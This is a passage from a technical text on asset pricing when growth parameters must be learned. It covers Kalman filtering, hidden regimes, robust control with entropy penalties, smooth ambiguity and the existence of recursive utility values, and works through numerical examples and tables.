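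The same method works when there is no formula for the value. The appendix to *Growth Uncertainty, Rational Learning, and Option Prices* applies it to a production economy with two growth regimes. The household sees the current regime but has to learn six parameters, and eight numbers describe its beliefs about them. The solver first finds the value in the known-parameter economy for many combinations of parameters, because the household might end up learning any of them. It then works backwards in time, averaging over next period's growth and regime using the household's beliefs at that point. The value must be finite in every one of these known-parameter economies.

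How quickly the effect of learning fades depends on how often the data bear on the unknown parameter. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues study an economy that has a four-year depression about once a century. With γ = 4 and ψ = 2, they calculate what share of wealth a person would give up to have one parameter fixed at its expected value instead of learning its true value next quarter. For average growth during depressions, the share is 8.1 percent after a century of data and 2.6 percent after three centuries. For the probability that a depression continues, the share is 54 percent after one century and 35 percent after three. A century provides about 16 quarters of data on growth during depressions, but only one depression from which to judge how long they last. The effect of learning can therefore fade in principle but remain large for longer than any country has kept records.

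### A growth rate that drifts

Now let the mean move. Write μ_t for the mean that governs growth between t and t+1:

g_{t+1} = μ_t + σ ε_{t+1}

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + σ√q η_{t+1}

The shocks η are standard normal and independent of ε, and q is the variance of the mean's quarterly change divided by the variance of the consumption shocks. Nobody observes μ_t, so the learner estimates it with the Kalman filter (Kalman, 1960), which applies Bayes' rule to a quantity that changes over time. The filter begins with the same update as for a constant mean. The learner forecasts growth, observes the surprise and moves the estimate by a fraction A_t/(1 + A_t) of the surprise. This fraction, called the gain, is the share of the surprise's variance that comes from not knowing the mean. The update reduces the variance of beliefs about μ_t to σ²A_t/(1 + A_t).

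The filter then adds a last step to allow for the drift. The best guess of μ_{t+1} is the same as that of μ_t, but its variance is larger by qσ². Putting the update and the drift together gives

A_{t+1} = A_t/(1 + A_t) + q

With q = 0 this is the updating rule for a constant mean. With q above zero, each observation removes A²/(1 + A) of uncertainty and the drift puts q back. A stops changing when the two are equal:

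A²/(1 + A) = q

For A to settle at 0.01, q must be about 0.0001. The gain then stays at 0.0099, and the estimate is a weighted average of all past growth, with an observation from 70 quarters ago counting half as much as the latest one.

The estimate is still a martingale, so b = β/(1 − β) and the earlier formula for the price of risk hold, with the new path for A_t. The table again uses γ = 10, ψ = 1, β = 0.994 and σ = 1.35 percent, and the learner starts with no information.

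| Quarters of data | Annual price of risk, constant mean | Annual price of risk, drifting mean (q ≈ 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 800 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The drift in the mean behind the last column is small. Its standard deviation is 0.013 percentage points per quarter, which adds up to about 1.1 points of annual growth over a century. After a century, someone who wrongly treated the mean as constant would make quarterly forecast errors only about 0.3 percent larger than someone who used the right gain. Yet the drift almost doubles the price of risk, so the answer depends heavily on an assumption that the data can barely test.

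Only part of the lasting increase is due to learning, because a drifting mean is a risk even for someone who can see it. If the person observed μ_t every quarter, the standard deviation of log D_{t+1}, the log stochastic discount factor, would be 0.48 a year, compared with 0.27 when the mean is constant. Having to infer μ_t raises it to 0.67, because a learner's news about growth arrives with the surprises in consumption. The two risks therefore can't diversify, as they partly do for someone who sees μ_t and gets news about growth that is unrelated to the quarter's consumption. The news is the same size in both cases, since in the steady state a revision has standard deviation σA/√(1 + A), which equals σ√q, the standard deviation of the moves in the mean.

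### Drift that reverts

A random walk can wander anywhere, which is a strong assumption for an economy's growth rate. Suppose instead that the mean is pulled back towards a known average, keeping a fraction ρ of its deviation each quarter. The last step of the filter then also shrinks the estimated deviation by ρ, and

A_{t+1} = ρ²A_t/(1 + A_t) + q

Let x_t be the estimated deviation from the average and guess that z_t = a + b x_t. Expected growth rises one for one with x_t, and the expected deviation next quarter is ρx_t. Matching terms in the recursion gives b = β(1 + ρb), or

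b = β/(1 − βρ)

This agrees with the general solution for growth driven by a stationary normal process in Christensen (2021), *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*. The revision part of the price of risk becomes (γ − 1) × β/(1 − βρ) × ρσA/√(1 + A). With q still at about 0.0001:

| ρ | Multiplier β/(1 − βρ) | Steady-state A | Annual price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
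| 1 | 166 | 0.010 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 62 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

Most of the extra price of risk is gone at ρ = 0.99, even though half of a deviation remains after 17 years. A revision now matters for a limited time, and there is less uncertainty because the mean stays close to a known value. Learning about a moderately persistent growth rate doesn't fade, but it has little effect, at least with this amount of drift.

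However, the average to which growth reverts is unlikely to be known, and learning about it does fade. *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) combines both kinds of learning. Growth in its models is the sum of an unknown constant and a hidden component that reverts to zero with persistence ρ. Hansen and Sargent fit two versions to US consumption per head from 1948 to 2009, one with ρ = 0.99 and one with ρ of about 0.5, chosen to match the data equally well. In both, uncertainty about the constant shrinks towards zero, but much more slowly when ρ = 0.99, because a long spell of weak growth could come from a low constant or from a low hidden component. With their estimates, average growth over 247 quarters has a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points a quarter in the persistent version, where the estimated constant is only 0.54, and 0.04 in the other.

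### Hidden regimes

Some models let the economy switch between a few growth regimes that people can't observe. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities* (Borovička and Stachurski, 2019) uses an example with two. Growth averages 0.70 percent a period in the good regime, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 0.13 percent in the bad regime, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The good regime continues with probability κ_1 = 0.93 and the bad one with probability κ_2 = 0.83.

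Beliefs are now one number, the probability p_t that the economy is in the good regime. To update it, the learner first works out the probability that the next period will be good,

f_t = κ_1 p_t + (1 − κ_2)(1 − p_t)

and then applies Bayes' rule to the growth that occurs:

p_{t+1} = f_t n_1(g_{t+1}) / [ f_t n_1(g_{t+1}) + (1 − f_t) n_2(g_{t+1}) ]

Here n_1 and n_2 are the normal densities of growth in the good and bad regimes. Suppose p_t = 0.90, so f_t = 0.854. Growth of 0.5 percent is a little below the good regime's average but still more typical of it than of the bad regime, so p rises to 0.92. Growth of 0.3 percent would instead cut p to 0.42. With more regimes, the learner does the same for each one and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

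In the Kalman filter, uncertainty follows the same path whatever the data, but with hidden regimes it depends on the data. Someone with p = 0.99 is nearly sure which regime the economy is in, yet one mediocre quarter can make them very unsure. Such shifts continue as long as the economy keeps switching regimes.

But the gap between the two regimes' growth forecasts shrinks each period to κ_1 + κ_2 − 1 = 0.76 of its previous size, so going from certainty of the bad regime to certainty of the good one raises the long-run forecast of log consumption by only 1.8 points. By comparison, a single quarter's typical revision in the random-walk example is worth 2.2 points of consumption in every period. Borovička and Stachurski find that a finite value exists for the same parameters whether or not the person can see the regime, because doubts about the current regime are temporary.

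### Fading memory

Uncertainty about a constant growth rate can also last if people forget. In *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory* (Nagel and Xu, 2019), growth has a fixed mean, but the agent gives older observations less weight. The gain is 0.018 a quarter, based on earlier survey evidence on how people form inflation expectations from experience. The agent's beliefs are therefore always as precise as an estimate from about 56 observations (1/0.018). With the preferences and volatility used in the tables above, the annual price of risk would stay at 1.00 forever.

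The estimate behaves exactly as in a steady-state Kalman filter with q of about 0.0003. Taken literally, that much drift would move annual growth by about 2 percentage points in a typical century, more than the average growth rate. This is hard to defend as a description of the economy. Nagel and Xu don't try to defend it as one, and they note that other researchers have struggled to match the gains in survey data with the gains that would be optimal given how much the data actually shift.

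Forgetting complicates any recursive value because it makes the law of iterated expectations fail for most payoffs. Given today's beliefs, the right response to next quarter's surprise is to move the estimate by 0.018/1.018 of it. The agent knows that they will actually move it by 0.018, a slight overreaction, and so expects later surprises to partly undo the move. As a result, averaging over the whole future with today's beliefs gives a different value from building it up step by step from the valuations the agent will make in each later quarter. Nagel and Xu use the step-by-step method, which they call resale valuation, because otherwise the agent would disagree with their own earlier valuations. With that choice, value and prices are the same as for someone who remembers everything and believes that the mean drifts.

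In this model, the weight on old data declines over time, but the weight on a prior opinion about μ does not. If the prior keeps a 10 percent weight in the estimate, the agent behaves as if growth reverts to the prior mean with ρ = 0.998. Even this slight reversion cuts the multiplier from 166 to 128.

### What the steady state leaves out

Researchers who model hidden states usually assume that learning has already reached its steady state. Value then depends only on the current estimate, through the same function at every date. Researchers also don't have to decide when the data began. Nagel and Xu ask whether a learner with full memory should start from today's electronic records, the first stock market or some other date, and there is no good answer. A steady state also avoids a price of risk that falls mechanically with time. In the constant-mean model, that fall gives stock valuations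 a stronger upward trend than Collin-Dufresne and colleagues find in the data.

Assuming the steady state leaves out the early period of wide uncertainty. In the example with q of about 0.0001, someone with 40 quarters of data has A = 0.026, compared with 0.010 at the steady state. Their true value is lower than the steady-state value function implies, by the equivalent of a 35 percent cut in consumption in every period. The gap is about 8 percent after 100 quarters and 1 percent after 200. Close to the steady state, the excess of A over its final level shrinks by a fraction of about 2A a quarter, so slower drift means a longer transition. With q ten times smaller, half the excess remains after 110 quarters, and a country with a century of data may not be near its steady state. Hansen and Sargent first run the filter on 247 quarters, then use the resulting uncertainty as the starting point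 for their actual sample.

To include the transition, the solver first finds the steady-state value function, then steps back through the larger values of A_t to the present, just as it does for a constant mean. Christensen describes the steady state as the boundary problem for a filter that has not yet converged. The known-parameter economy is the special case q = 0, in which the steady state has no uncertainty. If the steady-state equation had two solutions, working backwards from each would give two different values for the same person today. The transition can therefore have a unique solution only if the steady state does, as Christensen notes.

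## Doubting the model and doubting one's beliefs

The people in the examples so far trust their model of growth, even while estimating its parameters. After a century of data, the price of risk is 0.37 if average growth is constant and 0.67 if it drifts slowly, and the two cases are hard to distinguish in the data. A careful person might therefore want decisions that still work tolerably well if the model is wrong. The risk-sensitive recursion also describes this person, because the exponential certainty equivalent is also the solution to a worst-case problem.

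### The worst-case model

Call the probabilities the person uses the reference model. An alternative model gives the outcomes different probabilities, and h is the ratio of the alternative probability to the reference one, outcome by outcome. This ratio is never negative and averages 1 under the reference model. The alternative's expected value of V is E(hV), and its relative entropy is E(h log h), which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. Then

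Q_θ(V) = min over h of [ E(hV) + θ E(h log h) ]

The minimisation looks for an alternative that makes expected value low, but charges θ for each unit of relative entropy. To prove the identity, define

h* = exp(−V/θ) / E exp(−V/θ)

Taking logs gives V = Q_θ(V) − θ log h*. Putting this in place of V turns the expression in brackets into

Q_θ(V) + θ E[ h log(h/h*) ]

The expectation is now the relative entropy of h with respect to h*, which is zero at h = h* and positive otherwise. So the minimum is Q_θ(V), and h* gives the worst-case model.

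For the coin toss between 0 and 10 with θ = 5, the worst-case model raises the probability of 0 from 0.5 to 0.88. This lowers the expected value to 1.19. Relative entropy is 0.328, and multiplying it by θ gives a penalty of 1.64. The expected value plus the penalty is 2.83, which equals the certainty equivalent computed directly from the exponential average.

If V is normal, the tilt lowers its mean and leaves its variance alone. In the running example with log utility, next year's value is a linear function of the surprise in growth, so the worst-case distribution of growth is normal with the usual variance and the mean

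m_t − (γ − 1)σ²(1 + A_t/(1 − β))

After ten years of annual data, a learner with γ = 10 who estimates μ at 1.8 percent has a worst-case mean of −0.45 percent. For someone who knew that μ was 1.8 percent, the worst-case mean would be 1.36 percent. The learner's is so much lower because a bad year also lowers the estimate of μ for every later year.

The same shift is behind the price of risk. It is 2.25 points, or 0.98 standard deviations of next year's growth. This learner's price of risk was 1.00, and the remaining 0.02 is what someone with log utility and no doubts would ask. In general, when ψ = 1,

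price of risk = σ√(1 + A_t) + (shift in the mean)/(σ√(1 + A_t))

Hansen and Sargent describe the ratio h* as an extra factor in the stochastic discount factor that comes from doubts about the model. In the bad year of the running example, an extra unit of consumption was worth 6.7 times as much as in a year that matched the forecast. Lower consumption accounts for a factor of 1.05 and h* for a factor of 6.4. On this reading, almost all of the apparent reward for risk is compensation for doubts about the model.

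### What choices can tell apart

In 2001 Hansen and Sargent proposed multiplier preferences, which rank plans by the lowest value, across alternative models, of expected utility plus θ times relative entropy. Strzalecki (2011) worked out which patterns of choice they imply in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*. In his setting, a plan assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, but the states have no given probabilities.

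He starts from axioms by Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini. Apart from the usual requirements of consistency, continuity and monotonicity, two axioms matter here. Uncertainty aversion means that someone indifferent between two plans likes any mixture of them at least as much as either plan. Weak certainty independence means that when someone mixes two plans with the same sure lottery in the same proportion, the choice of sure lottery doesn't affect how they rank the mixtures. Together, the axioms imply that a person values a plan at the minimum, over alternative models p, of its expected utility under p plus a penalty c(p). Maxmin expected utility, which evaluates a plan under the worst model in a fixed set, is a special case.

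Strzalecki adds Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two plans pay the same outside some event, their payoffs outside it can't affect the choice between them. If at least three separate events matter to the person, c(p) must then be θ times relative entropy.

The proof first uses the sure-thing principle to show that the person averages some function φ of utility over the states. Weak certainty independence then implies that adding a constant to utility in every state adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent, measured in utility. This leaves only a linear or exponential φ, as it did for monotone recursive preferences.

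If payoffs depend only on states with no given odds, a person with multiplier preferences ranks plans exactly as an expected-utility person with utility −exp(−u/θ) does. As Strzalecki notes, such choices alone therefore can't distinguish the two. Most saving and investment choices are of this kind, so we can't tell from a price of risk whether investors fear risk or fear that their model is wrong.

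In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known odds.

Suppose someone with wealth of $100 and log utility can win $100 by drawing red. A bet on the known urn is worth $41.42 to them. If they have multiplier preferences with θ = 1, a bet on the unknown urn is worth $33.33. An expected-utility person with γ = 2 would value both bets at $33.33. Strzalecki suggests using the value of the known bet to measure the curvature of u, and then the value of the unknown bet to measure θ.

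The gap is larger for lifetime gambles. Suppose a coin toss sets consumption at 50 or 150 forever, and the person is certain that the coin is fair. With γ = 10 as risk aversion, they would accept as little as 54 a period in place of the toss. With log utility and enough doubt to treat growth risk as if γ were 10, they would need at least 86.6. The second answer is much easier to believe, which is the best argument for interpreting the formula as doubt. Hansen and Sargent point out that Tallarini interpreted the same formula as enhanced risk aversion.

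### How much doubt is reasonable?

A value of θ is hard to interpret on its own. In 2003, Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed judging it by how easily someone could tell the worst-case model from the reference model. As Hansen and Sargent describe the procedure, one simulates many samples from the reference model and counts how often the worst-case model has the higher likelihood, then simulates samples from the worst-case model and counts how often the reference model does. The average of the two error rates is the detection-error probability. It is 0.5 when the data are useless for telling the models apart and zero when a test never confuses them. A larger θ gives a higher probability.

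If μ is known, there is a formula. The two models differ in mean by d = (γ − 1)σ standard deviations a quarter, so with T quarters of data the probability is Φ(−d√T/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1.35 percent a quarter and log utility:

| Detection-error probability | γ with 40 quarters of data | γ with 400 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 20.7 | 7.2 |
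| 0.1 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 39.5 | 13.2 |

With a century of data, γ = 10 corresponds to a detection-error probability of 0.11. This is fairly strong doubt but not absurd.

The same γ implies a worst case that is easier to reject when μ must be learned than when it is known. Suppose the learner has 40 quarters of data and a tester will use the next 40 to decide between the learner's model and the worst case. With γ = 10, the probability of error is 0.07, compared with 0.35 if μ were known. Raising the learner's detection-error probability to 0.2 requires γ = 6, which lowers the annual price of risk from 1.27 to 0.72. Some of the largest effects of learning therefore require investors to guard against models that ten years of data would probably reject.

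One problem with the method is that the recursion keeps θ constant as the sample grows. The table shows that the γ that matches a given detection-error probability falls with sample size, and it would be reasonable for someone to trust a model more after it has worked for a century than after a decade.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider prefer to limit the set of models in each period, and Hansen and Sargent show how to translate this into a limit on relative entropy. The penalty θ then becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which can change over time. In the running example, a fixed limit of κ per period always allows a shift of √(2κ) standard deviations, so the price of risk would be σ√(1 + A_t) + √(2κ). The second term does not shrink as data accumulate. How much learning lowers the price of risk depends on whether the person fixes the penalty or the size of the set.

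### Two things to distrust

A learner relies on a model of how growth behaves given μ and on a posterior for μ, and either could be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) has useful terms for the difference. It defines ambiguity as uncertainty about which model in a given set is correct, assuming one of them is, and misspecification as the possibility that none of them is.

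Hansen and Sargent use one operator for each. Let V be next period's value:

T1 (V) = −θ_1 log E[ exp(−V/θ_1) | μ ]

T2 (W) = −θ_2 log E_t exp(−W/θ_2)

T1 holds μ fixed and takes the certainty equivalent over the shocks, which gives a number W for each possible μ. T2 then takes the certainty equivalent of W over the posterior. By the entropy identity, T1 guards against wrong dynamics and T2 against a wrong posterior. Someone with infinite θ_1 fully trusts the dynamics, and someone with infinite θ_2 fully trusts the posterior. The unknown μ could also be a hidden growth regime or a label for one of several models.

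The person keeps updating with Bayes' rule under the reference model and applies the distortions afterwards, so they do not have to solve a new filtering problem for every alternative model.

If θ_1 = θ_2 = θ, the inner log and the outer exponential cancel:

T2(T1(V)) = −θ log E_t E[ exp(−V/θ) | μ ] = −θ log E_t exp(−V/θ)

What remains is one certainty equivalent over the predictive distribution, which is the risk-sensitive recursion for a learner. The collapse to the predictive distribution also requires that period utility not depend on the hidden state. Log C_t satisfies this because the person sees their own consumption. (Hansen and Sargent put β inside the exponentials, so their θ is β times the one used here.)

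### Where the pessimism goes

There are two ways to apply the operators. In the first, next period's value depends on consumption and beliefs, as it did for the learner above. In the second, it depends on μ itself, as if the person would know μ from next period on, although their actions still can't depend on μ. Hansen and Sargent recommend the second when the person also distrusts how the hidden state evolves.

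In the running example, with ten years of annual data and both penalties set to match γ = 10, both give the same worst-case mean for next year's growth, but they divide the pessimism very differently.

| Percentage points taken off expected growth | Value depends on beliefs | Value depends on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the shocks (T1) | 2.046 | 0.436 |
| Distrust of the posterior (T2) | 0.205 | 1.815 |
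| Total | 2.251 | 2.251 |

When value depends on beliefs, a bad shock lowers value mainly by lowering next year's estimate of μ, so T1 accounts for most of the fear. When value depends on μ itself, the shock lowers only consumption, and T2 accounts for the fear of a low μ. With equal penalties, the price of risk is the same in both formulations. But if a person trusts the dynamics and distrusts only the posterior, expected growth falls by 0.2 points in the first formulation and 1.8 in the second. Anyone using two different penalties therefore has to specify which value function they mean.

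### When the penalties differ

When μ is unknown, growth is a compound lottery in which one draw picks μ and another picks growth given μ. The person cares only about the overall odds if the penalties are equal, but also about how the two draws produce them if the penalties differ.

For example, a fair coin pays 0 or 10. Another coin has an unknown bias and pays 10 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The two biases are equally likely, so the second coin also has even odds overall.

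| θ_1 | θ_2 | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| ∞ | 5 | 5.00 | 3.55 |
| 5 | ∞ | 2.83 | 3.99 |

Someone who distrusts only the weights on the two biases prefers the fair coin, as people do in Ellsberg's experiment. More surprisingly, in the last row, someone who distrusts the odds of each coin but trusts the weights prefers the coin of unknown bias, because its bias is almost certainly strong enough to make the result nearly predictable.

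*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that the two penalties reduce to one if and only if they are equal. Among power divergences, a class of distance measures, only relative entropy allows this reduction. If the penalties differ, the person's caution is a blend of the two, and the weight on θ_2 is the share of predictive variance that comes from differences among the models.

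In the running example, with value depending on beliefs, that share is A_t/(1 + A_t). Write γ_1 and γ_2 for the risk aversion that matches each penalty. The person then behaves as if

γ − 1 = [ (γ_1 − 1) + A_t(γ_2 − 1) ] / (1 + A_t)

After ten years of annual data, the share is only 9 percent. With γ_1 = 2 and γ_2 = 10, the blend is 2.7, and it falls toward 2 as the posterior narrows. The share varies across gambles, so choices among them could in principle reveal both penalties.

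### Smooth ambiguity

Decision theorists reached something similar to T2 from Ellsberg's experiment. In the smooth ambiguity model that Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, a person calculates expected utility under each model, applies a concave function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values, weighted by their beliefs about the models. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that worst-case rules can be too pessimistic and ignore how likely each model is. T2 with θ_1 infinite is the smooth model with an exponential φ.

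Nengjiu Ju and Jianjun Miao combined smooth ambiguity with the Epstein–Zin recursion in 2012, for an economy whose growth regime people can't see. Their certainty equivalent is

M_t = ( E_t [ ( E[J_{t+1}^(1−γ) | regime] )^((1−η)/(1−γ)) ] )^(1/(1−η))

where η measures aversion to not knowing the regime. If η = γ, the inner and outer powers cancel and the formula is ordinary Epstein–Zin on the predictive distribution. If ψ = 1, taking logs turns it into T2 applied to T1, with θ_1 = 1/((γ − 1)(1 − β)) and θ_2 = 1/((η − 1)(1 − β)). Montrucchio and Stanca use the value η = 8.864 in their version of the Ju–Miao economy.

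When ψ differs from 1, the power form is scale invariant but not monotone, like Epstein–Zin. Marinacci and colleagues show that a monotone recursive smooth ambiguity model must have an exponential φ. The choice between a power and an exponential certainty equivalent therefore arises for uncertainty over models, as it does for risk over outcomes.

Like T2, smooth ambiguity makes bad models look more likely. In a portfolio problem in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), moving from low to high ambiguity aversion cuts the distorted probability of the good state by about 0.45 on average, while a more optimistic prior raises it by only 0.16. The distorted probability therefore depends heavily on a taste parameter that nobody can observe directly. In earlier work reviewed in *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026), Michael Brandt, Qi Zeng and Lu Zhang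 assumed distorted learning rules for Epstein–Zin investors. With T2 or smooth ambiguity, the distortion instead follows from what the person stands to lose.

Because learning about a fixed μ fades, *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) recommends models whose hidden state keeps changing. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines smooth ambiguity, hidden regimes and multiplier preferences in one recursion whose state includes the posterior.

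### Worst-case beliefs that don't fit together

T1 applies to future value, while T2 adjusts the beliefs about μ inferred from past data. Hansen and Sargent show that the two can produce worst-case beliefs about the hidden state at one date that contradict those at the next.

The running example shows how, using the version in which value depends on μ. Today the worst case puts the mean of μ lower than the estimate by (γ − 1)σ²A_t/(1 − β). It also makes every shock lower on average by (γ − 1)σ². Suppose the person sees next year's growth and updates today's worst-case model with Bayes' rule. The result is a mean for μ that is lower than next year's estimate by

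β × (γ − 1)σ²A_{t+1}/(1 − β)

But the worst case they recalculate next year is below the estimate by the same expression without the β. After the bad year, when the estimate has fallen to 1.40 percent, the updated worst-case mean is −0.21 percent and the recalculated one is −0.25 percent.

The gap is small in any one year because β is close to 1, but it builds up. After twenty years, today's worst case would be only about half as pessimistic about μ as the one the person holds by then. The gap arises because the person discounts both future utility and future entropy penalties. The contradiction disappears when β = 1 and utility doesn't depend on the hidden state.

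Inconsistency over time in worst-case beliefs about hidden states has limited consequences, because people can act only on what they observe, and the worst-case probabilities of observed growth are consistent over time. Plans therefore stay consistent, and the usual methods of pricing assets still work. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) compares four versions of the problem with quadratic utility and normal shocks. All four have consistent worst-case beliefs about observed data, but only one has consistent worst-case beliefs about hidden states.

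### Committing to one worst case

In that consistent version, the worst case is chosen once, at date 0. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, study this as a game in which one player chooses the plan, the other chooses the model, and neither can revise the choice later. The entropy penalty is not discounted, so the effective penalty parameter at date t is again θ/β^t, and the decision maker becomes less cautious over time.

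Suppose that μ is known and γ starts at 10. With commitment, the worst-case model lowers annual growth by about 0.44 percentage points at first and 0.13 points after fifty years. Long-run average growth is then the same under both models. Without commitment, the reduction stays at 0.44 points, so a long enough record of growth would distinguish the two models.

When utility depends only on observed variables, the person under commitment can still summarise the past with the ordinary posterior. If utility depends on the hidden state, they need a distorted posterior, because past utility affects which states count as worst cases.

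Gary Chamberlain and Thomas Knox studied a narrower form of commitment, in which the parameter is fixed and the person chooses only a worst-case prior for it. The person then updates that prior by Bayes' rule, so the initial pessimism loses influence as data arrive. T2 instead tilts the current posterior again at every date.

For a learner with log utility, the version without commitment seems better, because nobody acts on the contradictory beliefs and caution doesn't depend on the date.

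### Fragile beliefs

So far the tilt has lowered estimated growth by an amount that depends on the date and not on recent news. With more than one model, the amount also depends on news. In *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, a consumer with log utility considers both of Hansen and Sargent's equally well-fitting models of US consumption growth, one with persistence of 0.99 and the other with about 0.5. The consumer starts with even odds on the two models, and after updating by Bayes' rule the odds are even again at the end of the sample.

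If U_1 is the value of consumption under the persistent model and U_0 its value under the other, T2 gives

tilted odds on the persistent model = Bayesian odds × exp( (U_0 − U_1)/θ_2 )

The persistent model has the lower value because its shocks last for years, which makes it riskier. Part of the gap in value stays between 7.25 and 7.46 throughout the sample, and the rest depends on recent growth. The persistent model predicts that high or low growth will continue, so the gap narrows after several good years and widens after several bad ones.

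Suppose that Bayes' rule puts 10 percent on the persistent model and that 1/θ_2 = 0.64, the value Hansen and Sargent use. With a gap of 7.4, the tilted probability is 93 percent. It falls to 78 percent if good times narrow the gap to 5.4 and rises to 98 percent if bad times widen it to 9.4. The consumer acts as if good times were temporary and bad times lasting, although nothing in the data supports this.

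When growth has been poor, the persistent model has the lower forecast. Another bad quarter then hurts the consumer both directly and as evidence for the persistent model, which the consumer fears, and the price of risk is high. When growth has been good, the persistent model has the higher forecast, so a good quarter is also evidence for the feared model, which offsets part of the benefit of the good news. In the main calibration, this effect is sometimes strong enough for the consumer to fear a good quarter.

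Hansen and Sargent choose the penalties one at a time. They set θ_1 so that the detection-error probability would be 0.4 if the hidden states were visible, then set θ_2 to bring the overall probability to 0.2. Other pairs of penalties also give 0.2 but lead to different behaviour. If the consumer trusts the dynamics entirely and doubts only the hidden states and model probabilities, the price of risk stays positive throughout. So the fear of good news in particular depends on how the two penalties are combined.

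The mechanism also helps explain a puzzling assumption in the Bansal–Yaron model, whose investors are certain that growth has a persistent component, even though it is hard to detect in the data. An investor with strong enough doubts would act as if the persistent model were certainly true, despite knowing that it is only one of two possible models. Changes in the Bayesian probabilities of the two models would still change the price of risk, an effect that is absent under the Bansal–Yaron assumption.

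### When every model is a simplification

Both operators keep a set of weights on the models. *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) drops the weights in its basic criterion. The person has a set of "structured" models, each with a substantive rationale, and regards all of them as simplifications. The person therefore considers every probability distribution, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest structured model. If the distance is relative entropy, the result is the lowest exponential certainty equivalent that any structured model gives. For the coin of unknown bias with θ = 5, this is 0.45, from the model with a 10 percent chance of winning. As θ_2 approaches zero, T2 gives the same result.

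That is very cautious, and a learner would find it hard to use, because evidence in favour of one model changes nothing until it rules another out. The article therefore also gives a more general criterion that allows Bayesian weights. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) objects that the Bayesian criterion in a 2023 version does not represent attitudes to ambiguity separately and implies a liking for ambiguity. In the coin example, the person with θ_1 = 5 and θ_2 infinite showed such a liking by preferring the coin of unknown bias. The 2026 paper proposes separate terms for beliefs about the models, attitudes to ambiguity and fear of misspecification. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) had already built both aversions into preferences for dynamic problems.

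Statisticians face a version of the same choice. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) studies a researcher who estimates a parameter while doubting the model that links it to the data. In one example, the data come from two teams. The researcher trusts the model for the first team's data but assumes nothing about the second team's, not even that the observations are independent. Relative entropy spreads doubt over the whole distribution, whereas a set of models like this one confines it to the part the researcher has reason to doubt. For a learner, a reason to doubt one thing, such as whether growth reverts to its average, may be more informative than a value of θ.

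In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, Hansen and Sargent (2019) apply this idea to growth. Their investor doesn't know which of several parametric models is best and suspects that all of them are wrong. The investor most fears that low growth will persist and high growth won't. This fear changes with the state of the economy, so the price of uncertainty varies over time even though the investor's preferences stay the same.

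## When the value is finite

Everyone in the examples so far has had a finite lifetime value, apart from a power-utility learner mentioned in passing. But a recursion for lifetime value can have no solution, just as no number solves Sargent and Stachurski's example, v = v + 1. Whether a solution exists depends largely on how much probability the person gives to extreme outcomes, and learning adds to that probability.

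### Bounded utility

Suppose that period utility u(x) depends on the state of the economy, x, and always lies between two fixed limits. The risk-sensitive recursion then gives a rule T that turns one guess about the value function into another:

(Tv)(x) = u(x) − βθ log E[ exp(−v(x')/θ) | x ]

Here x' is next period's state. A solution is a fixed point, a function that T returns unchanged.

T is monotone, so raising the guess in some states never lowers the result in any state. Adding a constant c to the guess raises the result by βc, because the entropic certainty equivalent rises by c and is then multiplied by β.

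If two guesses, v and w, differ by at most c in any state, then v ≤ w + c, and the two properties give Tv ≤ Tw + βc. Swapping v and w gives the same limit in the other direction, so Tv and Tw differ by at most βc. This makes T a contraction. The equation v = Tv can't have two bounded solutions, because T would leave both unchanged while shrinking the gap between them. A bounded solution exists because each time T is applied to its own output, the change is at most β times the previous change, so the guesses converge.

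For the job with a new coin toss every morning, T turns a guess w into 0.475 + 0.9w. Starting from zero, the guess is 3.09 after ten rounds and 4.73 after fifty, and it converges to 4.75. Convergence is slower at β = 0.994, where halving the error can take 115 rounds.

Sargent and Stachurski prove the result for economies with finitely many states. The proof works for any θ, and for any other certainty equivalent that rises by c when c is added to every outcome, such as the median. Log consumption has no upper limit in a growing economy, but the argument still works if consumption growth is bounded, because the log ratio z_t = log(J_t/C_t) follows a recursion with the same two properties, with growth in place of utility.

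The Epstein–Zin recursion is not a contraction in general. In a one-state example from Sargent and Stachurski, the transformed recursion is F(v) = (0.5 + 0.5v^(1/5))^5. It turns the guesses 0 and 0.00001 into 0.031 and 0.050, so guesses that started 0.00001 apart end up about 0.019 apart. Sargent and Stachurski prove by another method that a unique solution exists for any β below 1, as long as consumption takes finitely many levels and the economy can move between all of its states. If consumption grows, β below 1 is not enough to guarantee a solution.

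### An unknown average growth rate

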